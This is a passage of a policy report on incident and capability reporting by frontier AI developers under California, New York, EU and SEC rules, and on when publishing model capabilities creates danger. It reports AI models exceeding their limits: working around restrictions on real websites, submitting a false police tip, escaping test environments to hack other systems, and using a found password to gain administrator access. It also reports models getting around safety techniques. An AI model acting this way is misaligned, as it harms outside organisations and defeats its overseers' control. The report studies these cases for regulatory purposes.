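| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office in the European Commission |
| At a model's release | Public report, with risk summaries from large developers | Same as California | Report to the AI Office, with test results, under the Code |
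| Before release | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, on a schedule the office must accept | Notice that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold |
| After an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

None of the three laws routinely requires developers to report their customers by sector or to give advance notice before withdrawing a model. A regulator trying to work out how many banks would fail together would learn almost nothing from these reports.

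### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and has asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. In April, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. Neither law appears to have been overturned. In mid-November, New York's attorney general was still hiring for a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

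California and New York may also let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of each incident report. California's law doesn't require copies, so its emergency office could end up with no reports to pass on.

### Where the reports may go next

California's emergency office or its attorney general may send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The Federal Reserve, the FDA or the state's own bank regulator could therefore receive one, but the law doesn't require either office to share it. The law also doesn't mention foreign authorities such as the Bank of England. It contains no similar permission to share the summaries about internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

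SB 53 also protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they warn a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in such a role could warn the Federal Reserve, for example, without waiting for California to forward information.

Most other readers will get only incident totals. California's first annual report of anonymized, combined figures is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later.

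New York allows more sharing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and requires it to consider the need to coordinate with them. The law doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the European Central Bank counts. Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. The states then wouldn't have to build a secure channel, but someone in New York would still have to decide what to send.

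The office's place in state government may matter more than its powers to share information. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, puts the office inside the Department of Financial Services and has it report to the superintendent, who also supervises banks and insurers. Alston & Bird point out that the department can now oversee large AI developers whether or not they work in finance. If a developer reported the theft of a model that was good at breaking into networks, the superintendent could warn banks the same day, without having to persuade another agency that the report mattered.

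Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model may require them to update their risk assessments. The regulator could use the RAISE Act reports to tell them which models it means and what to look for.

This advantage is limited. The law restricts internal-use summaries to authorised staff, so bank examiners could read them only if the superintendent authorised it. National banks answer mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which would depend on New York to share the information. Hospitals and power companies gain nothing from the office's location, and a department used to supervising banks may be slow to see why a report matters to a hospital.

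In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible for policing "high-risk" AI systems that financial firms use in their services, unless a country chooses another authority. High-risk systems include those that judge a person's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Medical device authorities normally police AI in medical devices. Each country decides who polices AI used as a safety component in its electricity or water supply, and it might not choose the energy regulator.

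If these authorities can't finish investigating a high-risk system because they can't get information about the model inside it, they can ask the AI Office for that information. Bank supervisors otherwise lack this power. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities that supervise banks in the euro area should also tell the European Central Bank about anything they find that may interest it.

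A supervisor could use this route to learn why a credit-scoring tool rejects certain applicants. The route doesn't cover the fraud-screening tool whose supply chain ended at an unhelpful developer, because the Act leaves fraud detection out of the high-risk category. It also doesn't cover a model that attackers might use, because supervised firms might not be running that model. The high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

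Outside these cases, the Act does not require the AI Office to forward what it learns to banking, medical or energy regulators. Serious-incident reports are a partial exception, because developers must also send them to national authorities "as appropriate", though the Act doesn't specify when that is.

### A payments outage that nobody has to report

The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

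Suppose a faulty update disables a fraud-screening model for five days at eight banks, and each falls 900,000 payments behind, as in the stress-test example. Altogether, 7.2 million payments arrive late, so some people go without wages and some small firms can't pay suppliers.

Under both state laws, the developer would have to report this only if it fell into one of four categories:

- Somebody gained access to, changed or stole the model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work), and this led to death or injury. Nobody did.
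- A catastrophic risk came to pass. Even if the delays cost businesses $2 billion, and even if a court counted that as lost property, the model didn't help with a weapon, attack anyone or escape. It just stopped working.
- The developer lost control of the model, causing death or injury. Nobody was hurt.
- The model deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It deceived nobody.

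The outage is therefore not a "critical safety incident". The Code of Practice comes closer to covering it, because it includes disruption of critical infrastructure. But the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the developer could argue that this one was not irreversible because payments resumed after five days.

The state laws also leave out most of the attacks that bank supervisors worry about. If criminals steal $2 billion by directing a model step by step, the attack probably falls outside the definition because humans are overseeing the model. The person who reportedly used Claude Code to hack South Korean banks was presumably directing it too. In medicine, if three patients died because a model recommended the wrong doses, the case would not meet either state's test unless somebody had tampered with the model's weights or lost control of it. Under the Code, those deaths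 would be a serious incident.

The narrow definitions are meant to keep the number of reports manageable. If developers had to report every outage and every crime in which a model played a part, the California office could receive thousands of reports and lack the staff to read them. A sector regulator could handle a shorter list covering only its own sector, but none exists.

Small incidents can also add up. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, which found that neither had a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, and neither required reports of near misses.

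### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

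In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

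The case is a useful test because it affected a public body that had no way of knowing an AI model was responsible. Neither state law would have given it that information. Nobody died or was in imminent danger, so there was no critical safety incident to report. Even a critical incident would normally be reported to a state office, not to the organisation affected. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, may also fall below the computing threshold, and California only encourages reports about models below it.

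A shorter deadline might not have helped much either. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, and part of the delay in Philadelphia was in detecting the incident. For the police to learn sooner, Anthropic would have had to check more quickly what its models had done on outside websites. A bank regulator is in the same position. If a model under test files false fraud reports at a bank, the bank may see only odd web traffic, and the explanation will be in the developer's logs.

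Anthropic did publish its account, which gave other agencies a reason to check their own sites, but regulators can't count on every developer to publish voluntarily.

### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

The European Commission has more power to demand answers. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

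Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that another company's computers count as real-world conditions. The developers could answer that they never meant to test there. If the lawyers are right, the Act's incident duties would be weakest for unreleased models, the ones regulators know least about.

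The answers from a successful investigation would go to the Commission, which would use them to decide whether the companies had broken the law. A bank supervisor would want to know whether the escaped agents had found flaws in software that banks run, and would have to ask the Commission for that information.

### Who answers for Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November, so anyone can now download the model and run it without Moonshot's knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

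Moonshot's location doesn't exempt it from any of the three laws. The RAISE Act applies to models that developers deploy even partly in New York, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy a model. But Moonshot has duties under the state laws only if it used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, regardless of how good the model is at hacking. If it did, and its revenue is above $500 million, it must register in New York, which can fine it up to $3 million for repeated violations. If its revenue is lower, it must still report critical incidents, but it faces no penalty for failing to do so because the penalties apply only to large developers. New York would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

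The model is more likely to meet the EU's lower threshold. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact. The Commission's August 2025 list of the Code's first signatories included no Chinese developers. If Moonshot ignored the Commission, the Commission could restrict the model's sale in the EU, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

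Companies that use the model mostly don't inherit Moonshot's duties. According to DWT, a bank that runs Kimi on its own computers, or a cloud company that hosts it, isn't a frontier developer under the state laws. In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's responsibilities for it only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to make the original. The bank's supervisor can still question the bank, and may be able to question the cloud company, but neither company has to report on the model to the AI Office.

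Moonshot couldn't answer some questions even if it wanted to, because it has no logs from copies of its models that run on other people's computers. It can't count the banks that use those copies or tell whether criminals have removed the safeguards. Regulators would have to ask banks which open-weight models they run, as US examiners have begun asking about Chinese technology.

Capability is easier to check for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A government tester can download Kimi and run it against a simulated bank network without Moonshot's permission. Moonshot also released the weights twelve days after launching the model, which gave testers a chance to try it through the company's own service and warn firms before attackers could run private copies. No law required the delay, and the next developer may publish the weights on launch day.

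## What do the SEC's cyber disclosure rules teach about reporting to the public?

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors and oversees the markets for shares and bonds, has required listed companies to announce serious cyberattacks within days. Its rules show that a company can quickly tell the public about an attack without revealing technical secrets. But companies only have to report what matters to investors, which leaves out much of what the regulator of a hospital or a power grid needs. The rules now apply to Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

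### What companies must tell investors

The SEC (2023) adopted two main requirements because it believed that companies were reporting too few incidents and describing them inconsistently.

Companies must report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events between their regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would quite likely think it important when deciding whether to buy or sell the company's shares. The SEC set no minimum loss, because an attack can badly damage a company's reputation before anyone can put a figure on the harm. Once a company decides an incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", so it can't postpone a board committee's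 meeting to gain time.

Item 106 requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages material cyber risks, including those from its suppliers, and how its board and managers oversee that work.

The SEC had proposed asking companies whether an attack was continuing, whether they had fixed the problem and whether the attackers had taken data. It dropped these questions after commenters warned that the answers could help attackers. A company also needn't give technical details that would hamper its response to the attack.

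The US Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 30 days if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then extend the delay by up to another 30. In extraordinary cases involving national security, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more, for a maximum of 120 days. A bank regulator that thinks a filing would endanger the financial system can ask the Justice Department to seek a delay.

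Commenters asked the SEC to align Item 1.05 with other agencies' reporting rules. The SEC declined because the item serves investors "rather than the needs of regulatory agencies".

### The bank regulators' 36-hour notice

A separate rule from three bank regulators (the OCC, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC), *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), requires a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. An incident is serious if it has harmed a computer system or its data and has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, services to a material portion of customers, a major business line, or operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

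The last of these concerns the whole financial system, which a bank's shareholders have little reason to think about. The rule also covers accidents, such as a failed upgrade that locks customers out of their accounts. The bank can notify its regulator by phone or email, and only has to say that an incident has occurred. The agencies treat this information as confidential.

| | 36-hour notice | Item 1.05 | Item 106 |
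|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The bank's federal regulator, in confidence | Everyone | Everyone |
| What triggers it | Serious disruption, actual or likely, including from accidents | A cybersecurity incident that is material to shareholders | The annual report |
| Deadline | 36 hours after the bank's determination | Four business days after the company's determination | Once a year |
| What it contains | That an incident has occurred | Nature, scope, timing and effect on the company | How the company manages cyber risk |

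Suppose an intruder disables part of a listed bank's payment system over a weekend. At 9:00 on Monday the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report to its regulator, which it must notify by 21:00 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the bank decides that the incident is also material to shareholders, so the public filing is due four business days later, on the following Tuesday.

The regulator therefore has most of a week to ask other banks whether they have the same problem and to warn those that might. But both deadlines start to run only when the bank reaches a conclusion, so it might still have met them if it had taken ten days to work out what the intruder had done. New York's 72-hour deadline for AI developers has a similar weakness.

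The SEC says its rule doesn't stop a company from warning government agencies and similar companies as soon as it discovers an incident, and that such a warning doesn't necessarily mean the company has judged the incident material. A listed AI developer could therefore call a bank supervisor on the day it discovers an incident.

### How the rules have worked

Companies rarely use Item 1.05. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's count of 29 filings in two years, or about one every 25 days among thousands of listed companies. Another 50 companies reported incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary part of the same form. The count starts in 2024, when SEC staff told companies to use the voluntary item for incidents they hadn't judged material. Before that, some companies had filed under Item 1.05 while saying they expected no material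 effect.

A low count of filings could mean that few attacks are material or that companies are slow to classify them as material, and the filings can't show which. In 2023, the SEC thought companies were probably underreporting.

AT&T's July 2024 filing illustrates both the delay and the content of these reports. The company had learned in April that hackers had taken call and text records from nearly all its mobile customers. In May and June, the Justice Department approved delays in disclosing the theft. When AT&T filed, it said it didn't expect the theft to have a material effect on its finances. The filing disclosed a serious theft, but anyone who read only the sentence on finances would have thought it minor.

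Banks think the delay is too hard to get. In *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, SIFMA, the Independent Community Bankers of America and the Institute of International Bankers say that a company must give the authorities detailed information while it is still investigating. The Justice Department must then decide before the four days run out. Small companies may not have the staff to make the request in time.

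The same groups say that companies' yearly Item 106 reports have come to give similar accounts of committees, procedures and reporting lines. The groups have reason to stress this, since they want to abolish the item, but the claim is plausible because companies can copy wording that others have used safely, and the SEC had removed many of the details that would have distinguished the reports. A regulator could learn from such a report that a company has a plan for supplier failures, but probably not whether it works.

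Criminals have also used the rule to put pressure on victims. In November 2023, a ransomware gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, which makes lending software for banks, had failed to report the gang's own attack on it. The complaint was wrong on the law, because companies didn't have to start filing until 18 December. But Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner and former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that attackers have since mentioned the SEC's requirements in ransom negotiations. He added that a filing can strengthen an attacker's position by confirming that the damage is material. A company that files on time removes the threat of exposure but still gives the attacker that confirmation.

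### The campaign for repeal

In May 2025, the five banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the equivalent requirement for foreign companies, according to the SEC's record. In their April 2026 letter, they asked it to rescind Item 106 as well. They argue that companies would still have to disclose important cyber risks under the SEC's general rules, and could report incidents under Item 8.01 once they had reliable facts. They also argue that the shift towards voluntary filings shows companies don't need a separate requirement. This is weak evidence, because SEC staff had told companies to make that shift, and some may report voluntarily because they fear breaking the mandatory rule.

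The five banking groups' main argument is that a bank may have to disclose an attack publicly while it is still under way, before the authorities have had time to assess it and warn others. Financial institutions must already report cyber incidents confidentially under at least ten separate federal requirements. The groups have also lobbied Congress to keep a law that protects companies that share threat information privately.

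Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts a principled difference between private sharing and public disclosure but calls the two "complementary". Defenders need technical details, which they can exchange in confidence, while investors need to know the frequency and severity of attacks on a company. Without the rule, he told American Banker, the public would lose this information. He considers it "a stretch" to call the filings a roadmap for attackers, because companies don't have to say which flaw the attackers used.

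The banks reply that AI changes the danger. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America says that even a filing without details could tell automated attackers which bank to scan. American Banker cites British and Google assessments from 2024 and early 2025 that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, but those are too old to settle the matter, because by May 2026 a model had completed AISI's entire simulated network attack in most attempts. Still, a faster attacker gains little from a filing that doesn't identify a flaw. The filing shows that one company's security staff are busy, which the attacker may already know if customers have been complaining about an outage. The remaining risk seems modest, and the SEC accepted in 2023 that some would remain.

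The case for repeal is also stronger for banks than for other companies. If the SEC dropped Item 1.05, bank regulators would still receive their notice within 36 hours. Other regulators may depend more on the public filing. Federal privacy rules give a listed hospital company that loses patient data up to 60 days to notify patients and the health department, so the department may learn of the attack from the SEC filing first. CIRCIA, the law that will require infrastructure companies to report incidents to the government, would fill part of this gap once its rule takes effect.

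SEC chair Paul Atkins is reviewing the whole system of company disclosure, and commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the cyber rule in 2023, is now in the majority. The SEC has already proposed loosening other requirements. On 5 May 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, and later that month the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules. In September, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding its rule on shareholder proposals, and Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes a plan to cut what companies reveal about executives' pay. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing Item 1.05 or Item 106, so both remain in force.

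### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it could sell shares. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's was, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Some of those words concern harm to the sectors that regulators oversee. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned that people could misuse its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks". Anthropic also said that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

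These warnings are frank but too general for a sector regulator to act on. A warning about "infrastructure attacks" doesn't tell an electricity regulator whether a model can reach a utility's control systems, or when that model will go on sale. Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from shareholders who later lose money, so they have a reason to list many dangers but little reason to say how likely each one is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company actually played down the danger, mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly.

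The account of incidents is more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and saw someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A bank supervisor could use this account to ask banks whether they would detect a similar intrusion.

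The financial warnings may be more useful to regulators than they seem. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. If it missed certain payments, it could lose access to the computers that run its models. A bank planning for losing access to a model should therefore consider its supplier's finances as well as attacks and faulty updates.

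Anthropic didn't have to include Item 106 information in its prospectus. The SEC's investor advisory committee had recommended requiring it from companies about to list, because they may face greater cyber risks, but the SEC decided against this to limit costs. Anthropic's first Item 106 report should come with its first annual report in 2027, unless the SEC drops the requirement before then. Investors are also unlikely to get AI-specific disclosures. The five banking groups note that Atkins declined to require these in December 2025, saying the general rules already cover important AI risks.

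### What a listed AI developer would have to announce

Item 1.05 would probably cover the theft of a leading model's weights, because the thief would have entered the developer's systems without permission and shareholders would care a great deal about losing the company's main product. The developer would have to report the theft even if nobody had been hurt. Under the California and New York laws, by contrast, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. For a listed developer, the SEC filing might therefore be the first official report that US regulators see.

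In the filing, the developer would have to explain how the theft affected its business, but not how well the stolen model can break into a bank's systems. The Attorney General could also delay the filing for months, when banks would most need the warning. A developer should therefore tell the sector regulators directly, without waiting for the public announcement.

Other events would probably fall outside Item 1.05. The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them. When a developer's model breaks into another organisation, the developer's own systems may be safe. The victim might have to file if it is a listed company, but it may not know that a model was responsible. A developer's own faulty update is not unauthorised, even if it stops banks from screening payments. A bank would have to tell its regulator about that outage within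 36 hours if the disruption was serious enough, so the bank rule is better suited to failures of AI services.

A jump in a model's hacking ability is not an incident. Shareholders may even welcome it, because the developer can sell that ability to companies that want to find flaws in their own systems.

### What shareholders and hospitals care about

Suppose the eight banks that fell 7.2 million payments behind after a faulty update each pay Anthropic $10 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year. Losing all eight banks would reduce that by $80 million, or about 0.1%. The outage might still be material if it damaged Anthropic's reputation or led to large lawsuits, but the late wages would count toward materiality only to the extent that they hurt Anthropic.

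The gap is wider for a hospital. A rural hospital that pays $100,000 a year for a model contributes less than 0.0002% of that revenue. If the model failed during a night shift, patients could be in danger, yet no reasonable investor would sell the developer's shares over it. A larger developer can fail more customers before the failures matter to its shareholders.

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims. Pharmacies struggled to fill prescriptions, and some hospitals went weeks without payments from insurers. The day after discovering the attack, UnitedHealth filed a report under Item 1.05, the SEC's category for material cyber incidents, but said it had not determined that the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack eventually cost UnitedHealth billions of dollars. The filing gave the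 public early notice, but a health regulator that relied on the company's financial assessment to judge the danger to patients would have badly underestimated it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the same criticism of the prospectus, which treats harms to other people as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

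In a better statement, a developer could tell a hospital regulator roughly how many hospitals depend on each model, how often the service has failed and how much notice customers get of changes. None of this would help an attacker much if the developer gave only totals. But the regulator would also need the hospitals' names, which the developer would have to provide privately.

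## When does publishing what a model can do create danger?

The same fact about an AI model can help a regulator protect a sector and help an attacker harm it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Test scores seldom help an attacker much, but details of an unrepaired flaw can, so the software's maker normally needs to hear about the flaw before the public does.

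### Who gains from a published fact

Specific data can be dangerous, as in Bostrom's example of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous too, because knowing that something is possible may be all a skilled person needs to work out the rest. Facts that are already public can do more harm if someone draws attention to them. Attackers have many possible targets, and public discussion of a sector's worst weaknesses helps them choose.

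Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. For example, if a developer published a hacking score for every model except one, thieves could infer that the unscored model was worth stealing.

Bostrom lists harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication makes sense when the disclosure mostly helps defenders, and secrecy makes sense when it mostly helps attackers, as with an army's plans. When it would help both a great deal, it may be best to share the information only with trusted defenders.

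Secrecy works best against someone who gets only one try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares it to a hidden pit on a path, which may catch the first trespasser but not the friends who saw him fall. Hackers can attack their own copy of a program as often as they like, so they soon find its hidden defenses. Similarly, hiding the score on hacking tests of an AI model already on sale achieves little, because attackers can try the model themselves.

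Swire also thinks secrecy suits defenders who can identify one another and have somebody in charge. The European Central Bank can write privately to the banks it supervises and order them to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency must reach tens of thousands of water systems and has little power over their cybersecurity, so a public warning may be its only practical choice.

### From scores to working details

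Information about what a model can do is more dangerous to publish the closer it comes to instructions for causing harm. An overall score is the safest kind to publish. When the UK AI Security Institute published Claude Mythos Preview's average score on the institute's simulated attack, supervisors learned that weakly defended networks were in more danger. The score also showed attackers that the model was worth having, but it didn't show them how to break into a network.

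Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, such as completing a whole simulated attack, is slightly riskier because the news may encourage others to attempt the same. But this is also the fact most likely to make a supervisor order faster repairs, so the benefit will usually outweigh the risk.

The methods that drew out the ability are more sensitive. Testers often get better results by giving a model particular instructions and tools, and anyone who knows the method can repeat it if the model is on sale. Defenders want these methods too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in May the company offered its tools for finding flaws to qualifying customers' security teams on request, without releasing them to everyone.

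The most dangerous things to publish are specific details, such as an unrepaired flaw in a named product or the steps for making a pathogen more harmful. Details of a flaw lose most of their value to attackers once everybody has installed the repair. Biological details may stay dangerous indefinitely, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be repaired the way a product can.

A score can also be too specific to publish safely. If a developer reported that its model broke into one make of pump controller in eight of ten attempts, attackers would know which make to study. The developer could publish a result for industrial equipment in general and tell only the manufacturer and the regulator which make it tested.

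### Telling the software's maker first

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. The maker gets time to write a repair, and the deadline discourages delay. Evidence suggests that holding back details slows attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way, and found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure. That study predates today's AI models, which can work out many of the missing details.

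Attackers can often learn how to exploit a flaw from the patch that fixes it. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so they can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. This used to be slow work for specialists. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports on tests that Anthropic's researchers ran on flaws in Firefox and Windows. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch comes out. Yet *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that even critical systems can stay unpatched for months or years.

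Attackers are also more likely to find the flaw without help. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different people increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects one to stay private for 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will cut the maker's notice to 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if not. Project Zero still gives 90 days but will move to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

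Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because software makers objected to a sudden cut. They feared it would expose users before makers had learned to work faster. They also thought some makers might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details once a patch exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full details, so that users can install the patch. Project Zero has abandoned a similar wait because it thinks the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. The delay probably still hinders attackers who lack a good model, but a bank should act as if the details were published with the patch.

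The backlog of reported flaws is also large. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were recent, and some may be false alarms because Anthropic sent many without an outside check. But Anthropic has told maintainers with overdue serious flaws that they have another 30 days, and it plans to publish those flaws under the new policy from January. Sector regulators should therefore be ready for a batch of newly public flaws early in 2027, some of which may have no repair.

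### How long should private notice last?

Suppose 1,000 firms use a program with a serious flaw, and a regulator can warn all of them privately. Each day, 5% of the firms still exposed fix the flaw. After t days, 1,000 × 0.95^t firms remain exposed, which is about 215 after 30 days.

Meanwhile, attackers have a 2% chance each day of finding the flaw themselves. The chance that they have found it by day t is 1 − 0.98^t, or about 45% after 30 days.

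| Days of private notice | Firms still exposed at publication | Chance attackers already know | Average number exposed when attackers first learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 215 | 45% | 360 |
| 60 | 46 | 70% | 285 |
| 90 | 10 | 84% | 277 |

The last column allows for attackers either finding the flaw before publication or reading about it on the day. It equals roughly 275 + 725 × 0.931^t, where t is the number of days' notice and 0.931 is 0.98 × 0.95. The first month of notice spares an average of 640 firms, and the next two months spare only 83 more. On these numbers, 30 days is a sensible limit. If better models raised attackers' daily chance of finding the flaw to 10%, they would have a 96% chance of finding it within those 30 days.

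The result depends heavily on how fast firms can repair their systems. If utilities had to wait for a chance to stop their equipment, and so repaired only 1% of the remaining systems a day, 740 of the 1,000 would still be exposed after 30 days. Anthropic's new policy allows for such delays by letting the company agree a longer timetable for critical infrastructure.

The example also assumes that firms can start repairs at once. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. Until a patch is ready, firms can only take other precautions, such as switching off the faulty feature. Once 1,000 firms have the patch, an attacker could probably get a copy and work backwards from it to find the flaw, so the daily chance of discovery would rise sharply. Private notice is most useful before the patch goes out, if firms have some other way to protect themselves.

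### Nervous depositors, dependency maps and trade secrets

A true report that a named bank has a serious unrepaired flaw could hurt the bank without any attack, because depositors may leave if they expect others to. Bostrom describes a similar effect among drivers at a junction with vandalised signs. Each driver trusts the cars ahead over a vague memory of the route, so if the first two go the wrong way, everybody may follow. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still join the queue. A supervisor can avoid this by publishing figures for the whole sector and dealing with the weak bank in private. (Banks also worry about early publicity under the SEC's cyberattack rules.)

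A map of which banks depend on which providers would help a supervisor plan for simultaneous failures, but it would also help an attacker choose a target. Many of the connections may already be public, since providers often advertise their customers, but a complete map would save the attacker from having to assemble them. Bostrom points out that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. European authorities publish the names of providers they consider critical to finance. They could add the share of important services that depends on the few largest providers, but they shouldn't publish which banks' payments would stop if a particular provider failed.

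Some disclosures mainly harm the developer. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects on security and competition as largely separate questions, and a regulator should make developers do so too. The number of hospitals that use a model might interest a competitor but would hardly help a hacker, so the developer has a reason to keep it from competitors but not from the regulator.

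### Benefits and risks by category

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026), Charnock and three colleagues weigh these considerations for models that developers use for their own research and other sensitive work. Much of the analysis also applies to the models they sell.

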